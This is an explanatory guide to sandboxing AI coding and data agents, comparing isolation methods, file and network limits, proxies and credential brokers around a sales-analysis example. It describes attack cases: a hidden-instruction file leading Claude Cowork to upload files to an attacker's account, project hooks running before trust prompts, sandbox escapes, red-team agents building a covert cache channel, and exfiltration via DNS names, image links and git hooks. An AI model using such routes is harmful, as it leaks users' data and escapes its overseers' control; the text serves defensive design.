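A virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel. When the script opens the sales file, that kernel finds it on a virtual disk and may be able to read it from memory without involving the host. Otherwise, the kernel requests a numbered block of data from the virtual disk, and a program on the host reads that block from a disk image without needing to interpret the file's path. Since the payroll file isn't on the virtual disk, even code that has taken over the guest kernel can't get it by requesting more blocks.

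A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses the processor to keep the guest out of the host's memory. A flaw in the hypervisor could still let code escape. Firecracker, a microVM system that Amazon developed for its cloud services, reduces that risk by offering the guest only a few simple devices, mainly a disk and a network card. An attacker could still look for flaws in those devices or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that Firecracker relies on to control the processor's virtualisation features.

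Firecracker runs ordinary Linux programs, but the company has to supply a guest kernel, a disk image and a Linux server with virtualisation support. A rented server is often already a virtual machine and may not be able to run another inside it. Firecracker's designers left out shared folders to keep it small, so the backend has to put the sales file on a virtual disk or send it another way.

Full virtual machines need the same support from the processor but offer more devices, including displays and shared folders, and many can run operating systems other than Linux. A shared folder makes it easy to work on the user's files. When a program in the guest opens one of these files, the guest kernel passes the request to a file-sharing service on the host, which opens the real file. That service must block requests for files outside the folder, and a bug in it could expose files that a separate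 virtual disk would have kept out of reach.

Virtual machines take seconds to start and occupy gigabytes, while containers take milliseconds and occupy megabytes, according to a rough comparison by Oxide (2026), a company that sells servers for running virtual machines. MicroVMs reduce the difference. Virtual machines are also harder to monitor from outside. When companies tried Claude Cowork, the security software on their computers couldn't detect activity inside its virtual machine.

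Code running under separate kernels can still share hardware. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (October 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI found that agents in separate microVMs on one host could pass information through their shared hardware. A company that has to rule this out for two particular runs should put them on different physical machines.

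### Why the products chose differently

Because claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, the main danger is that one customer's code will reach another customer's data or the company's infrastructure. A temporary gVisor container suits claude.ai because it keeps the code away from the host's kernel and can be deleted when the session ends. Anthropic doesn't compare gVisor with microVMs, but it cites gVisor's long record against well-resourced attackers.

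Local coding agents have to work with what is already on the developer's laptop. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that many developers customize their laptops and change them whenever they like. Reproducing such an environment in a container takes work, and some tasks depend on tools that run on the host. Codex therefore restricts commands within the existing environment. Claude Code's process sandbox has the same advantage.

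This convenience brings risks. Compilers and other tools need files from all over the computer, so Codex lets commands read widely by default. Other programs on the laptop may also trust files that the agent changes. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a package in the project folder, and the developer's editor later runs that package outside the sandbox. Moving the agent into a virtual machine wouldn't prevent this if the machine shared the folder with the editor.

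Anthropic gave Claude Cowork, which is used by office workers, a virtual machine whose limits don't depend on the user's judgement. Anthropic's rule is to "match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight". A developer can usually read a shell command and decide whether to let it run with fewer restrictions, but most office workers can't. Asking them to approve an exception would make them responsible for a decision they aren't equipped to make.

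The rule explains the difference between Claude Code and Cowork, but a designer should also consider whether the user is watching. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight provides no more oversight than an office worker would. Anthropic accounts for this by offering a container configuration for running Claude Code unattended.

The model and the task matter too. Willison argues that sandboxes are especially important for smaller, cheaper models because they make more mistakes and follow injected instructions more readily. The security engineer akingscote (2026) argues in *Sandboxing and AI* that an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a local coding agent, while tests of a model's hacking abilities need a whole system of controls. In those tests the model is supposed to look for security flaws, so the designers should expect it to find some in the sandbox.

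### Where to run the agent loop

A developer who has chosen a sandbox for the model's code still has to decide where to run the harness. It can run inside the sandbox with the code, or run outside and send the code in. Anthropic has tried both with Cowork.

Cowork's first version ran the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, and no process outside could exempt it from the restrictions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can therefore lead it to run a command without them, which Cowork's original design ruled out.

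Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine was less reliable, however. When the virtual machine failed to start, the loop couldn't start either, so the user couldn't use the product, even to help find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still reply to the user and help with debugging.

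Anthropic says moving the harness out of the virtual machine had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the model's code can reach. That code is as restricted as before, but flaws in the harness now matter more. The harness processes the model's requests and the tools' results on the user's computer, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it would already be outside the virtual machine. A future version of the harness could also include a tool that runs commands directly on the user's computer, which the original design would have made impossible.

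Keeping the harness outside the sandbox is also more secure, because code inside can't easily change the program that supervises it. Willison chose this arrangement partly to stop agents from modifying themselves or their immediate surroundings, and partly because the boundary is easier to audit.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a set of components for building agents, also separates the two. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), this keeps credentials out of the environment where the model's code runs. It also lets a task continue in a new container if the first one is lost, because the agent's state is stored elsewhere.

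A built-in tool that edits files on the host would bypass the sandbox, just as an MCP server running outside the sandbox can. Willison's instructions for Pi, one of the coding agents he tested, turn off the agent's built-in tools and have it use tools connected to the sandbox instead.

The harness should also fail closed, which means refusing to run code when the sandbox isn't available. It could run the code directly on the host so that the user can finish the task, but the code would then run without the sandbox's protection. The model can still explain the problem to the user.

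### Keeping the enforcement outside

The component that enforces a limit should sit outside the code it restricts, where that code can't change or bypass it. OpenAI's first Windows prototype didn't meet this standard. It tried to block network access with environment variables (settings that programs can read when they start) that directed traffic to a dead address. It also put dummy versions of some networking programs where the system would find them before the real ones.

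These measures stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". The final version runs commands under separate Windows accounts. The operating system's firewall blocks one of these accounts from the network, even if a program ignores the settings.

Configuration files also need protection, because code that can edit its sandbox's settings may be able to loosen the restrictions on the next run. Codex keeps its configuration folder read-only even when the surrounding project is writable.

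In September 2026, ilSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host* reported two flaws in Codex, both since fixed. In both, part of the enforcement was inside the environment it was supposed to control.

Some of a virtual machine's limits depend on components inside it. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork. Two work from outside the guest kernel and would keep working even if an attacker gained full administrative rights in the virtual machine. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic deliberately kept them minimal. Those four can still stop mistakes and less capable attacks, but the host depends on the outer two if the guest kernel is compromised.

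### Standard components and custom additions

Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up across its products, while the flaws appeared in what it had built around them. The most serious incident involved a custom proxy meant to control network access. Anthropic says this is because researchers and attackers have spent years looking for weaknesses in the standard components, while new software hasn't had the same scrutiny.

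The evidence is a few incidents at one company. Custom parts may also fail more often because they have harder jobs. A hypervisor has to keep the guest away from the host, while a network proxy has to decide which of many legitimate-looking requests could cause harm. Even so, it is reasonable for developers to use established software for the main boundary, write as little as possible around it, and concentrate security reviews on the new parts. Anthropic did this when it prepared claude.ai for release.

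Developers sometimes have to build their own sandbox. OpenAI had no ready-made one for Codex on Windows, so it combined access lists, restricted tokens, user accounts and firewall rules. Each part was well established, but the combination was new and needed two more programs to set it up and run commands.

Standard components have serious flaws too. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teams of its agents had found ways to escape virtual machines during security tests. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual-machine systems.

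The conditions favoured the attackers, since OpenAI gave the agents its source code and configuration details and the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI reported these results itself, and Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* notes that outside evaluators haven't verified every fix.

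The escapes are evidence that age alone doesn't make standard components safe. But they give a company little reason to write its own hypervisor, since capable agents could search that for flaws too. When one organisation finds a flaw in a widely used component, its discovery can lead to a repair that protects everyone who installs it. OpenAI says it contributed fixes to open-source software. Companies need to install such updates quickly, because a published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was.

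A company can use more than one layer of isolation where an escape would be especially damaging. OpenAI's training environment combines restricted containers with lightweight virtual machines and network controls. akingscote also prefers nested defences that include gVisor. The layers should depend on different software as far as possible. If a process sandbox runs inside an ordinary container, one flaw in the kernel they share could defeat both.

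### Choosing for the sales agent

The table compares the main options. It leaves out restricted interpreters, which shouldn't serve as the only protection against untrusted code.

| Isolation | What enforces the limit | What the code still shares with the host | Main costs and requirements | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | Language runtime | Runtime's process, kernel and hardware | Programs and libraries need special builds | Small programs with few dependencies |
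| Process sandbox | Host's kernel | Kernel, hardware and much of the installed software | Different rules and setup for each operating system | A developer's agent needs the tools and files already on the computer |
| Ordinary container | Host's kernel | Kernel and hardware | An image with everything the program needs | The code is fairly trustworthy, or a stronger boundary surrounds the container |
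| gVisor | Sentry, with the host's kernel behind it | Hardware and limited use of the kernel | Some programs fail or run slowly | Untrusted Linux code runs on ordinary servers |
| MicroVM | Processor and hypervisor | Hardware and the hypervisor's part of the kernel | Virtualisation support, a guest kernel and a disk image | Untrusted code needs its own kernel and the servers support it |
| Full virtual machine | Processor and hypervisor | Hardware, hypervisor and any shared folders | Virtualisation support, more memory and a slower start | Desktop users can't judge commands, or the code needs another operating system |

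The sales agent needs Python, a few data libraries and one file. A process sandbox on the analyst's laptop would also expose other software that the agent doesn't need. The analyst knows what the regional totals should look like but can't review the Python that calculates them, so the isolation shouldn't depend on her approving the code.

The company therefore runs the code in a gVisor container on one of its own Linux servers. Each task gets a new container with Python and the data libraries already installed, and the harness deletes the container when the task ends. Before deployment, the company runs some typical analyses to check that its libraries work under gVisor.

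The agent loop runs outside the container, under an account that has no access to payroll or other unrelated files. If the container can't start, `run_python` returns that failure as an error, and the harness never runs the script directly on the server. A microVM would also work, and would be better if the company already had servers set up for it or began running code for other businesses. For one company's sales reports, gVisor provides a strong enough boundary without requiring virtualisation hardware.

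## Limiting the files and network addresses the code can reach

The gVisor container keeps the sales agent's code away from the host's kernel, but the company still has to decide which files to put in the container and whether to connect it to a network. If the company puts the whole finance folder in the container, the code can read payroll data without escaping the container.

### Why file and network limits need each other

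If the company lets the code read only the sales file but leaves the network open, the code can still send the whole file anywhere. It can also download and run a program that the model didn't write, or connect to an attacker's machine and take commands from it.

If the code has no network access but can read any file, data can still get out through the model. Code that can read payroll can print it. The harness adds the output to the model's context, and the model can copy the salaries into the tracker post, which the tracker tool sends over its own network connection.

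Letting the code write to any file is even more dangerous. On a Mac, the file `.zshrc` in the user's home folder holds commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. If the agent ran on the analyst's laptop and its code could change that file, the new commands would run outside the sandbox the next time she opened a terminal, with her full rights and network connection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists other files with similar effects. Altered settings for Git, the version-control program, can redirect sensitive data to an attacker, and a fake copy of Python in the right folder can run when the user starts Python.

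Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox is effective only if it limits both file and network access. Without the network limit, a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

Codex's default profile lets commands write to the workspace, usually the project folder that the user has opened, and to the system's temporary folders. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the workspace's `.codex`, `.agents` and `.git` folders stay read-only, along with everything in them. The `.codex` folder contains Codex's own configuration. The `.git` folder contains hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example when a developer saves a version of the project. An agent that could write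 a hook could get its code to run outside the sandbox the next time the developer triggered that hook. The developer might not notice the hook beforehand, because hooks don't appear in `git diff`, a command for reviewing changes, as Docker's *Security model* warns. In some projects `.git` is a pointer to a folder elsewhere, and Codex then protects that folder too.

Codex restricts reading much less, because developers' tools need files from outside the project. OpenAI accepts that files containing API keys (passwords that programs use to log in to services) may stay readable. Blocking network access reduces the risk, because a command that reads a key can't upload it directly.

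Claude Code's sandbox has similar limits, but the user has to turn it on with `/sandbox`. Without it, Claude Code relies mainly on asking the user for permission. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so an approved command can reach protected university data or authentication keys. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands run with the sandbox on can write to the folder they run in, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can read the entire computer except for certain denied folders.

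Users of both products can restrict reading further. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a profile that denies access to the whole disk except the workspace and the few system folders that common tools need. A rule for a folder overrides a rule for the folder that contains it, and if two rules are for the same path, the one that denies access applies.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. In Claude Code, a user can block reads of the home folder but allow reads of the current project, which is written as a dot in the settings. *Claude Code Sandboxing* notes that the dot means the project only in the project's own settings file. In the user's personal settings it means `~/.claude`, Claude Code's configuration folder, so the same rules would leave the project blocked. Codex can deny access to all files whose names end in `.env`, which often contain passwords. On Linux and Windows, however, it may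 search for matching files only to a set depth before the sandbox starts, so deeper files may stay readable.

Willison's external sandboxes have the opposite default, under which commands can use only the folders that the user mounts, or makes available inside the sandbox. She chooses whether each folder is read-only or writable. The sandbox then has to contain its own tools, but the sales agent needs none of the analyst's tools, so the company can use this stricter default with little difficulty.

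### Changed files that run later

A file limit applies while a command runs, but the files the command writes remain afterwards. The altered package in OpenAI's earlier example is hard to notice because Git often ignores the folder that holds such packages, so the change may not appear in the list of modified files. If the editor uses the package to tidy code on saving, saving any file runs the package.

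OpenAI gives the same warning about scripts, build steps, startup files and shared folders. Most files in a software project are meant to run or to affect something that runs, and the agent's job is to change them, so protecting a few more folders wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI relies on the model's training, a weaker protection, to cover what the sandbox can't. A developer can add stronger protection by running the agent's changes only in another sandbox until someone has reviewed them, and by reinstalling packages from their original source.

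An agent that works on data can avoid most of this. For example, the sales agent's code writes only to its temporary folder, which no other program uses.

### Mount modes and symbolic links

Claude Cowork's users often want the agent to change their documents, so a scratch folder isn't enough. Anthropic offers three modes for a folder that Cowork mounts in its virtual machine:

- Read-only suits source material, such as last year's accounts.
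- Read-write lets the agent create, change and delete files.
- Read-write-no-delete lets it create and change files but not delete them.

The third mode prevents a clean-up command from emptying a folder of contracts. It presumably can't prevent the agent from replacing a contract's text with something useless, since that changes the file without deleting it. A company still needs backups or saved versions of anything it would miss. Administrators can also limit which folders users may mount.

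Software that checks paths has to allow for symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location. For example, a user might share a folder called `reports` that contains a link called `latest` pointing to a payroll folder elsewhere. A program that checks the path `reports/latest` before following the link will approve it, because it starts with a permitted folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens the payroll folder. Anthropic's fix is to follow all links first and check the resulting path. The program should then open that path rather than `reports/latest`, because another process might change the link after the check.

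Links are less of a problem inside a container with its own view of the files. If the sales agent's script creates a link to a payroll path, the link leads nowhere. Preparing the container takes more care, because anyone who can edit the company's sales folder could replace the sales file with a link. Before copying the file in, the harness should resolve its path and confirm that the result is an ordinary file in that folder.

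### Settings that took effect too early

Write-protecting the configuration doesn't help if the harmful settings come with the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three of them, code ran before the user had agreed to anything.

In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review someone's proposed changes. The project's settings file for Claude Code defined a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code was supposed to ask whether the developer trusted the folder before acting on its contents. But it read the settings at startup, before asking, so the attacker's command ran whatever the developer would have answered. The other two cases had a similar structure.

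Anthropic fixed all three flaws by having the software read and run project settings only after the user accepts the folder. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for connections from the same computer like a request from the internet. A stranger may have written the input, even though these actions feel local and therefore safe.

The fix prompts the developer at the right point, but a developer who clicks "yes" out of habit still lets the hostile settings take effect as they did before.

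### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations.
- Block writing outside the workspace.
- Block writing to configuration files wherever they are, including inside the workspace.

Codex's defaults largely meet NVIDIA's requirements on network access and on writing outside the workspace, though they allow writing to temporary folders. NVIDIA's rule on configuration covers more than Codex's three protected folders, including the settings of every application involved and files such as `CLAUDE.md` that give agents standing instructions. To comply, a company using Codex has to add rules for the other tools its projects use. OpenAI's sample profile does this for `.devcontainer`, a folder with settings for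 development containers.

NVIDIA also wants the agent to be unable to change configuration files even with the user's approval, so users have to edit them by hand. It suggests several tiers of access for everything else. A company-wide list blocks the most sensitive paths, and no user can override it. The agent can read and write freely inside the workspace. Specific exceptions can allow other actions, such as reading one particular key, and anything else requires approval each time.

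These recommendations come from the red team's experience, and NVIDIA gives no figures for how many attacks each control stops. The vulnerabilities in Claude Code are independent evidence that configuration files are a security risk, since at least one of them used a settings file to run a command.

NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not treat it as mandatory. The company should make it mandatory for the sales agent, because the agent always has a permitted way to publish what it reads.

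### How a request leaves a closed sandbox

A small change to the sales agent's task could create a need for the network. Say the company sells in several currencies and the script has to fetch exchange rates from `rates.example.com`. A sandbox with no direct route to the internet can handle this through a proxy, a program that forwards network requests for other programs:

1. The harness starts the proxy outside the sandbox and leaves one channel leading to it. In Claude Code this is a Unix socket, a connection between programs on the same computer.
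2. The harness sets environment variables that tell programs to use the proxy. Codex puts `HTTP_PROXY` and `ALL_PROXY` in every process that a command starts, according to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026).
3. The script asks the proxy to connect it to `rates.example.com` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
4. The proxy compares the name with its rules. In Codex's proxy an empty list permits no outside destination, and a rule that denies a domain overrides any rule that allows it.
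5. The proxy looks up the site's numeric address. Codex refuses the request if the lookup fails or if the address belongs to the user's own computer or a private network.
6. If the request passes, the proxy connects to the site and copies encrypted data in both directions.

The environment variables are the same kind of setting that programs could ignore in OpenAI's first Windows prototype. Here they only point programs to the sandbox's one route to the network. A program that ignores them and tries to connect directly fails because that route is the only one.

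The address check in step 5 protects services that accept any connection from the same network, such as an internal database with no password. Without it, the owner of a permitted domain could point its name at the database's address, and the proxy would connect the script to the database. Even with the check, the owner could change the address between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a complete defence would have to connect to the exact address the proxy checked. It recommends a further control at a lower level of the network if an attacker might control the domain's records.

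Even looking up a domain name's address can leak data. The name can contain a few dozen characters of stolen text, and if it is in an attacker's domain, the lookup system eventually sends it to the attacker's server. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated, trusted servers. A proxy can also check a name against its list before looking it up.

### What the proxy can read

Once the connection is open, the proxy can identify the site the script is using and measure how much data passes in each direction, but encryption hides the page requested, the account used and the contents. The proxy therefore can't distinguish a script that downloads exchange rates from one that logs in to the same site and uploads the sales file. Claude Code's built-in proxy works like this, and *Claude Code Sandboxing* notes that permission to reach `github.com` can therefore become a way to send data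 out.

A proxy can read the rest of an encrypted request if it decrypts the traffic. It presents its own certificate in place of the site's, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the real destination. Programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificate for this to work. *network proxy* (2026), the code for Codex's proxy, describes decryption as an optional addition that would let the proxy restrict a request's method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for sending data. Blocking POST makes uploads harder, although a GET request can still carry some data in its URL.

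Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a more flexible proxy. A developer writes a short program for each destination, and the proxy runs it on every request. The program can log the request, change it or cancel it, so it could permit one function of a service and refuse the others. Claude Code's online version has a proxy for Git, which checks, among other things, that the agent sends its changes only to the branch (line of development) that the user configured.

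Decryption has drawbacks. The proxy handles every password in the traffic, some programs reject any certificate except the site's own, and each custom rule is new code that may contain mistakes. Checking the name may be enough for a site that only publishes exchange rates, but it isn't enough for a site where strangers can open accounts and store files.

### Deciding when to open the network

Coding agents need the internet mostly to install packages, and much of that work can happen before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version has worked this way since its launch. The *Addendum to OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes containers that are set up with the user's code and tools, then cut off from the internet before the model begins. In the current version, a setup phase installs packages with the network on. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet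 access for that environment, in full or for a list of domains.

The two phases work well because the user provides the setup script, and it finishes before the model has read anything. An attacker's instructions in the project therefore can't influence the model until the network is off. However, the packages can still be malicious, and they are downloaded while the network is on. The agent also can't install a package that the setup script left out.

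The same idea would solve the exchange-rate problem. The harness can fetch the rates before the task starts and put them in the container as a second file, so the model's code doesn't need network access.

The domains an agent will need on a developer's laptop are harder to predict, so both companies combine a list of known domains with approval for the rest. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox first needs a new domain, Claude Code asks the user. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's policy for its own staff. The policy permits OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login page, blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It also lets Codex contact services on the developer's own computer, which the default settings block. Developers often need this access to test what they build, but it also exposes any other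 service listening on that computer.

Codex users who turn the network on should check that the proxy is on too. In the older style of configuration, the proxy is a separate setting that is off by default, so enabling the network alone gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. In the newer permission profiles, enabling the network without listing any domains also gives full access.

Codex's web search tool runs outside the command sandbox, so its access is controlled separately. By default, it searches a cache of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of visiting live sites. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected instructions on arbitrary live pages, but it still advises users to treat the results as untrusted, since a page may have contained an attack when OpenAI stored it. The cache also blocks one way of leaking data. Fetching a live page sends the page's full address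 to whoever runs the site, and an agent following injected instructions could put stolen data in that address, while a cached lookup never contacts the site. OpenAI requires cached search for its own staff. If a user removes the sandbox, Codex switches to live search unless configured otherwise.

### How files left Cowork through a permitted address

Claude Cowork limited which files code could reach and had an allowlist of network addresses, but an outside party still found a way to get files out. Anthropic had to let Cowork's virtual machine contact `api.anthropic.com`, which programs use to access Anthropic's models and related services, because Cowork can't work without it.

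The attack began with a malicious file in a folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through Anthropic's Files API. Because the upload used the attacker's key, the files went to the attacker's account.

Every limit worked as designed. Claude was allowed to read the folder, and the proxy let the attacker's upload through because its destination, `api.anthropic.com`, was on the list of allowed addresses. Legitimate Cowork requests went to the same address with a different API key, but the proxy didn't check keys. Blocking the address would have stopped both the attack and Cowork.

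Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to its API. When a Cowork session starts, the virtual machine receives its own temporary credential, called a session token. The proxy passes only requests that carry this token and rejects requests with any other key, including one hidden in a file. It also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data themselves, which could have opened another route around the filter.

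After this repair, an agent following injected instructions can still call the API, but only as part of the user's own session, so it can no longer upload data to a stranger's account. The repair doesn't prevent the injection, so Claude could still follow the hidden instructions and damage files in the shared folder.

Anthropic explains that its servers couldn't make this check because they can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. Only the virtual machine can identify the session's key. But because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine rather than on the user's computer, code that took full control of the machine could presumably bypass it, and the outer filter would still permit the address. The fix therefore protects much better against an agent that an attacker has tricked than against code that has taken over the guest kernel.

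### What an allowlist entry permits

After the Cowork case, Anthropic came to see each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations, because an entry lets the code use every function available at that address. In that case, the entry that let code query a model also let it upload files to any Anthropic account.

Even familiar entries on a list of permitted addresses can be risky. A developer may permit GitHub so that an agent can download code, but anyone with a GitHub account can also publish code and write comments. Docker warns that its default list contains broad patterns such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides the AI services an agent might need. GitLab, another code-hosting company, adds that an agent that takes over a permitted service can also use that service's connections.

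Before allowing an address, a company should ask whether a stranger could receive data there. If the site only publishes information and keeps no uploads, the main remaining risk is that its owner can read the data in the requests. If anyone can open an account and store something, the company needs a further limit. It can restrict requests to its own account, as Anthropic did, or use a proxy that decrypts traffic to limit which of the site's functions the code can reach. It can also block the address in the sandbox and offer the one function the agent needs as a separate tool.

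The sales agent already reaches the tracker through a separate tool. The reputation of the tracker's domain matters much less when the model can't choose what to do there.

### The sales agent's file and network policy

The policy has to cover the harness and the tracker server as well as the container, because both run outside the container and need network access.

| Part | Can read | Can write | Can contact |
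|---|---|---|---|
| Python container | Python, its libraries and `/data/sales.csv` | `/scratch`, up to 500 megabytes | Nothing |
| Harness | Its own program and settings, and the company's sales folder | Its logs and the folder where it prepares each container | The model's provider, the container system and the tracker server |
| Tracker server | Its own program and settings | Its logs and the identifiers of earlier posts | The tracker's address |

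Before each task, the harness copies the sales file and mounts the copy read-only, so a flaw in the mount wouldn't expose the original to changes. The container's other files are also read-only, except those in `/scratch`. The container has no proxy because it isn't allowed to connect to any network address. The harness passes scripts in and collects their output through the container system, which doesn't require a network connection inside the container. The policy settings are on the server under an administrator's account, so neither the container nor the model can change them.

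Under this policy, a script that tries to open payroll data or contact an outside address fails. A script can still read every customer's name, price and comment, and print them. The harness then sends that output to the model's provider, so the closed container doesn't keep the sales data inside the company. The company has to accept the provider's terms for handling the data or, before making the copy, remove the columns the analysis doesn't need.

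The model can also put confidential data in the post. The body can hold 2,000 characters, enough to list 50 customers and the prices they pay at 40 characters per line.

A post could send data beyond the tracker if the tracker displays images from outside addresses. The model might include an image link whose URL contains customer data. When a colleague opened the post, her browser would request the image and deliver the data to the site's owner, even though neither the container nor the tracker server had contacted that site. The company's server should therefore submit the body as plain text and remove any links and images, which the regional summary doesn't need.

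## Keeping credentials away from the code

The sales agent's container needs no passwords because the tracker tool runs outside it. This is harder to arrange for other agents. A coding agent, for example, may have to download a private project from GitHub and upload its changes from inside the sandbox. GitHub accepts these requests only with a credential, a secret such as a password or token that proves whose account is making the request.

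Developers often supply credentials as environment variables, which any program in the sandbox can read. A secrets manager is a service that encrypts passwords and controls who can fetch them. But OpenAI warns that if the harness copies a secret from it into the sandbox when a run starts, the agent's code can read the secret there.

Code that has read a credential can print it, save it to a file or include it in the changes it uploads. Anyone who finds the copy can use it from any computer until somebody revokes it, which can be months after the sandbox has shut down.

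### How a credential broker handles a request

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds a secret to an approved request, so the code never holds it. Suppose the exchange rates in the earlier example came from a paid service, and the script had to fetch them itself with a key. A broker would handle the request like this:

1. The harness puts a placeholder in the container instead of the key. The script includes the placeholder in its request, exactly as it would include the real key.
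2. The request goes to the broker, which decrypts it so that it can change the header that carries the key. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a broker that uses a temporary certificate for this.
3. The broker checks the destination. It may also check the operation, for example to allow fetching rates but not changing the account's payment details.
4. The broker takes the real key from its store, substitutes it for the placeholder, and forwards the request.
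5. The service's reply comes back through the broker. The agent software in dvergr's *Boundary secret injection* also removes the key from replies, in case a service repeats it.

The broker protects the secret only if the code can't get the secret another way. *Credential proxy*, from the documentation for the secrets tool fnox, warns that a program running under the user's own account can ignore the proxy and fetch the secret itself. Credentials on a laptop can have the same weakness. OpenAI keeps its staff's Codex logins in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for passwords. This is safer than a plain file, but the sandbox still has to stop the agent's code from querying the keyring.

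The way a broker inserts the secret can also stop the code from substituting its own account at a permitted address. Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, overwrites the header that carries the credential, whatever the code put there. This would block an upload that uses an attacker's key, like the one that took files out of Cowork, but only if the service accepts keys in no other place.

### Four implementations

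Claude Code on the web gives each task a virtual machine containing the user's GitHub project. Git runs inside the machine and logs in to a proxy with a credential that works only there. The proxy verifies the credential, swaps it for the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

When Anthropic introduced this proxy in October 2025, the proxy included the branch check mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, an older version of the product's documentation, describes a similar restriction. The current version, *Cloud environments*, says the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push (an upload of changes) can update, though it still rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. A company that relied on the original check now has to protect its branches with GitHub's own rules.

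The proxy also blocks requests to GitHub's programming interface for projects that aren't attached to the session. It blocks GraphQL, a query format in which every operation goes to the same address, probably because that address doesn't identify the project. As a result, some standard commands for managing issues and proposed changes don't work.

OpenAI's Agents API, a public beta according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, lets developers supply their own sandbox while OpenAI runs the harness. A program in the sandbox needs a key to connect to OpenAI and receive commands, and OpenAI does not try to hide this key from the agent's code. According to OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the developer creates a separate environment key with every other permission set to "None", so it can only connect environments. The application key, which can start sessions and run models, stays outside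 the sandbox. For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends an external broker that the developer configures.

Nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, creates a stand-in credential for each tool call. A proxy outside the sandbox gets the real credential from a store such as the operating system's keychain or 1Password. Help Net Security's *Nono* reports that the tool's authority expires when the call finishes, so if the code hides a copy of the stand-in in a file, that copy should be useless by the next call.

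AWS's Strands Box, a developer preview for Macs, sends network traffic through a gateway that swaps placeholders for real keys. Swapping doesn't work for requests to AWS, because they carry a signature that the sender calculates from a secret key, not the key itself. The gateway signs these requests itself, according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*. Kortix, another sandbox system, leaves such keys in the sandbox, where the code can read them.

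Restricting a key that the code can read, as OpenAI does, is simpler than running a broker, but it works only if the service can issue a key that is nearly harmless. A broker can protect an ordinary, powerful key, but it adds software that the operator has to trust. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the interpreters and network components in Strands Box could contain bugs that let code bypass its rules. A broker is also an attractive target because it holds the real secrets.

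### Scope and duration

If a broker adds an administrator's token to every request, the code can do whatever the administrator can. The company therefore has to limit the operations the agent can perform, the resources it can use and how long the permission lasts.

NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows how to limit which operations an agent can perform. The sandbox's proxy lets the agent read from GitHub's API but blocks the request methods that create, change or delete things, so the agent's attempt to add a file called `hello_world.py` fails. Methods are only a rough guide to what a request does, because on some services creating a post and deleting a project both use POST. The broker therefore also has to check the request's address or contents.

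Both the broker and the service can limit which resources the code can reach. Claude Code's GitHub proxy restricts each session to its attached repositories, but the token behind it may cover many more. A user can connect her account with `/web-setup`, which sends Anthropic the token that GitHub's command-line program uses. Anthropic's *Web quickstart* explains that sessions she starts can then access any repository the token can access, until she removes it. If the proxy had a flaw, only the token's permissions would limit the damage, so it is worth using a token with fewer permissions even when the code can't see it.

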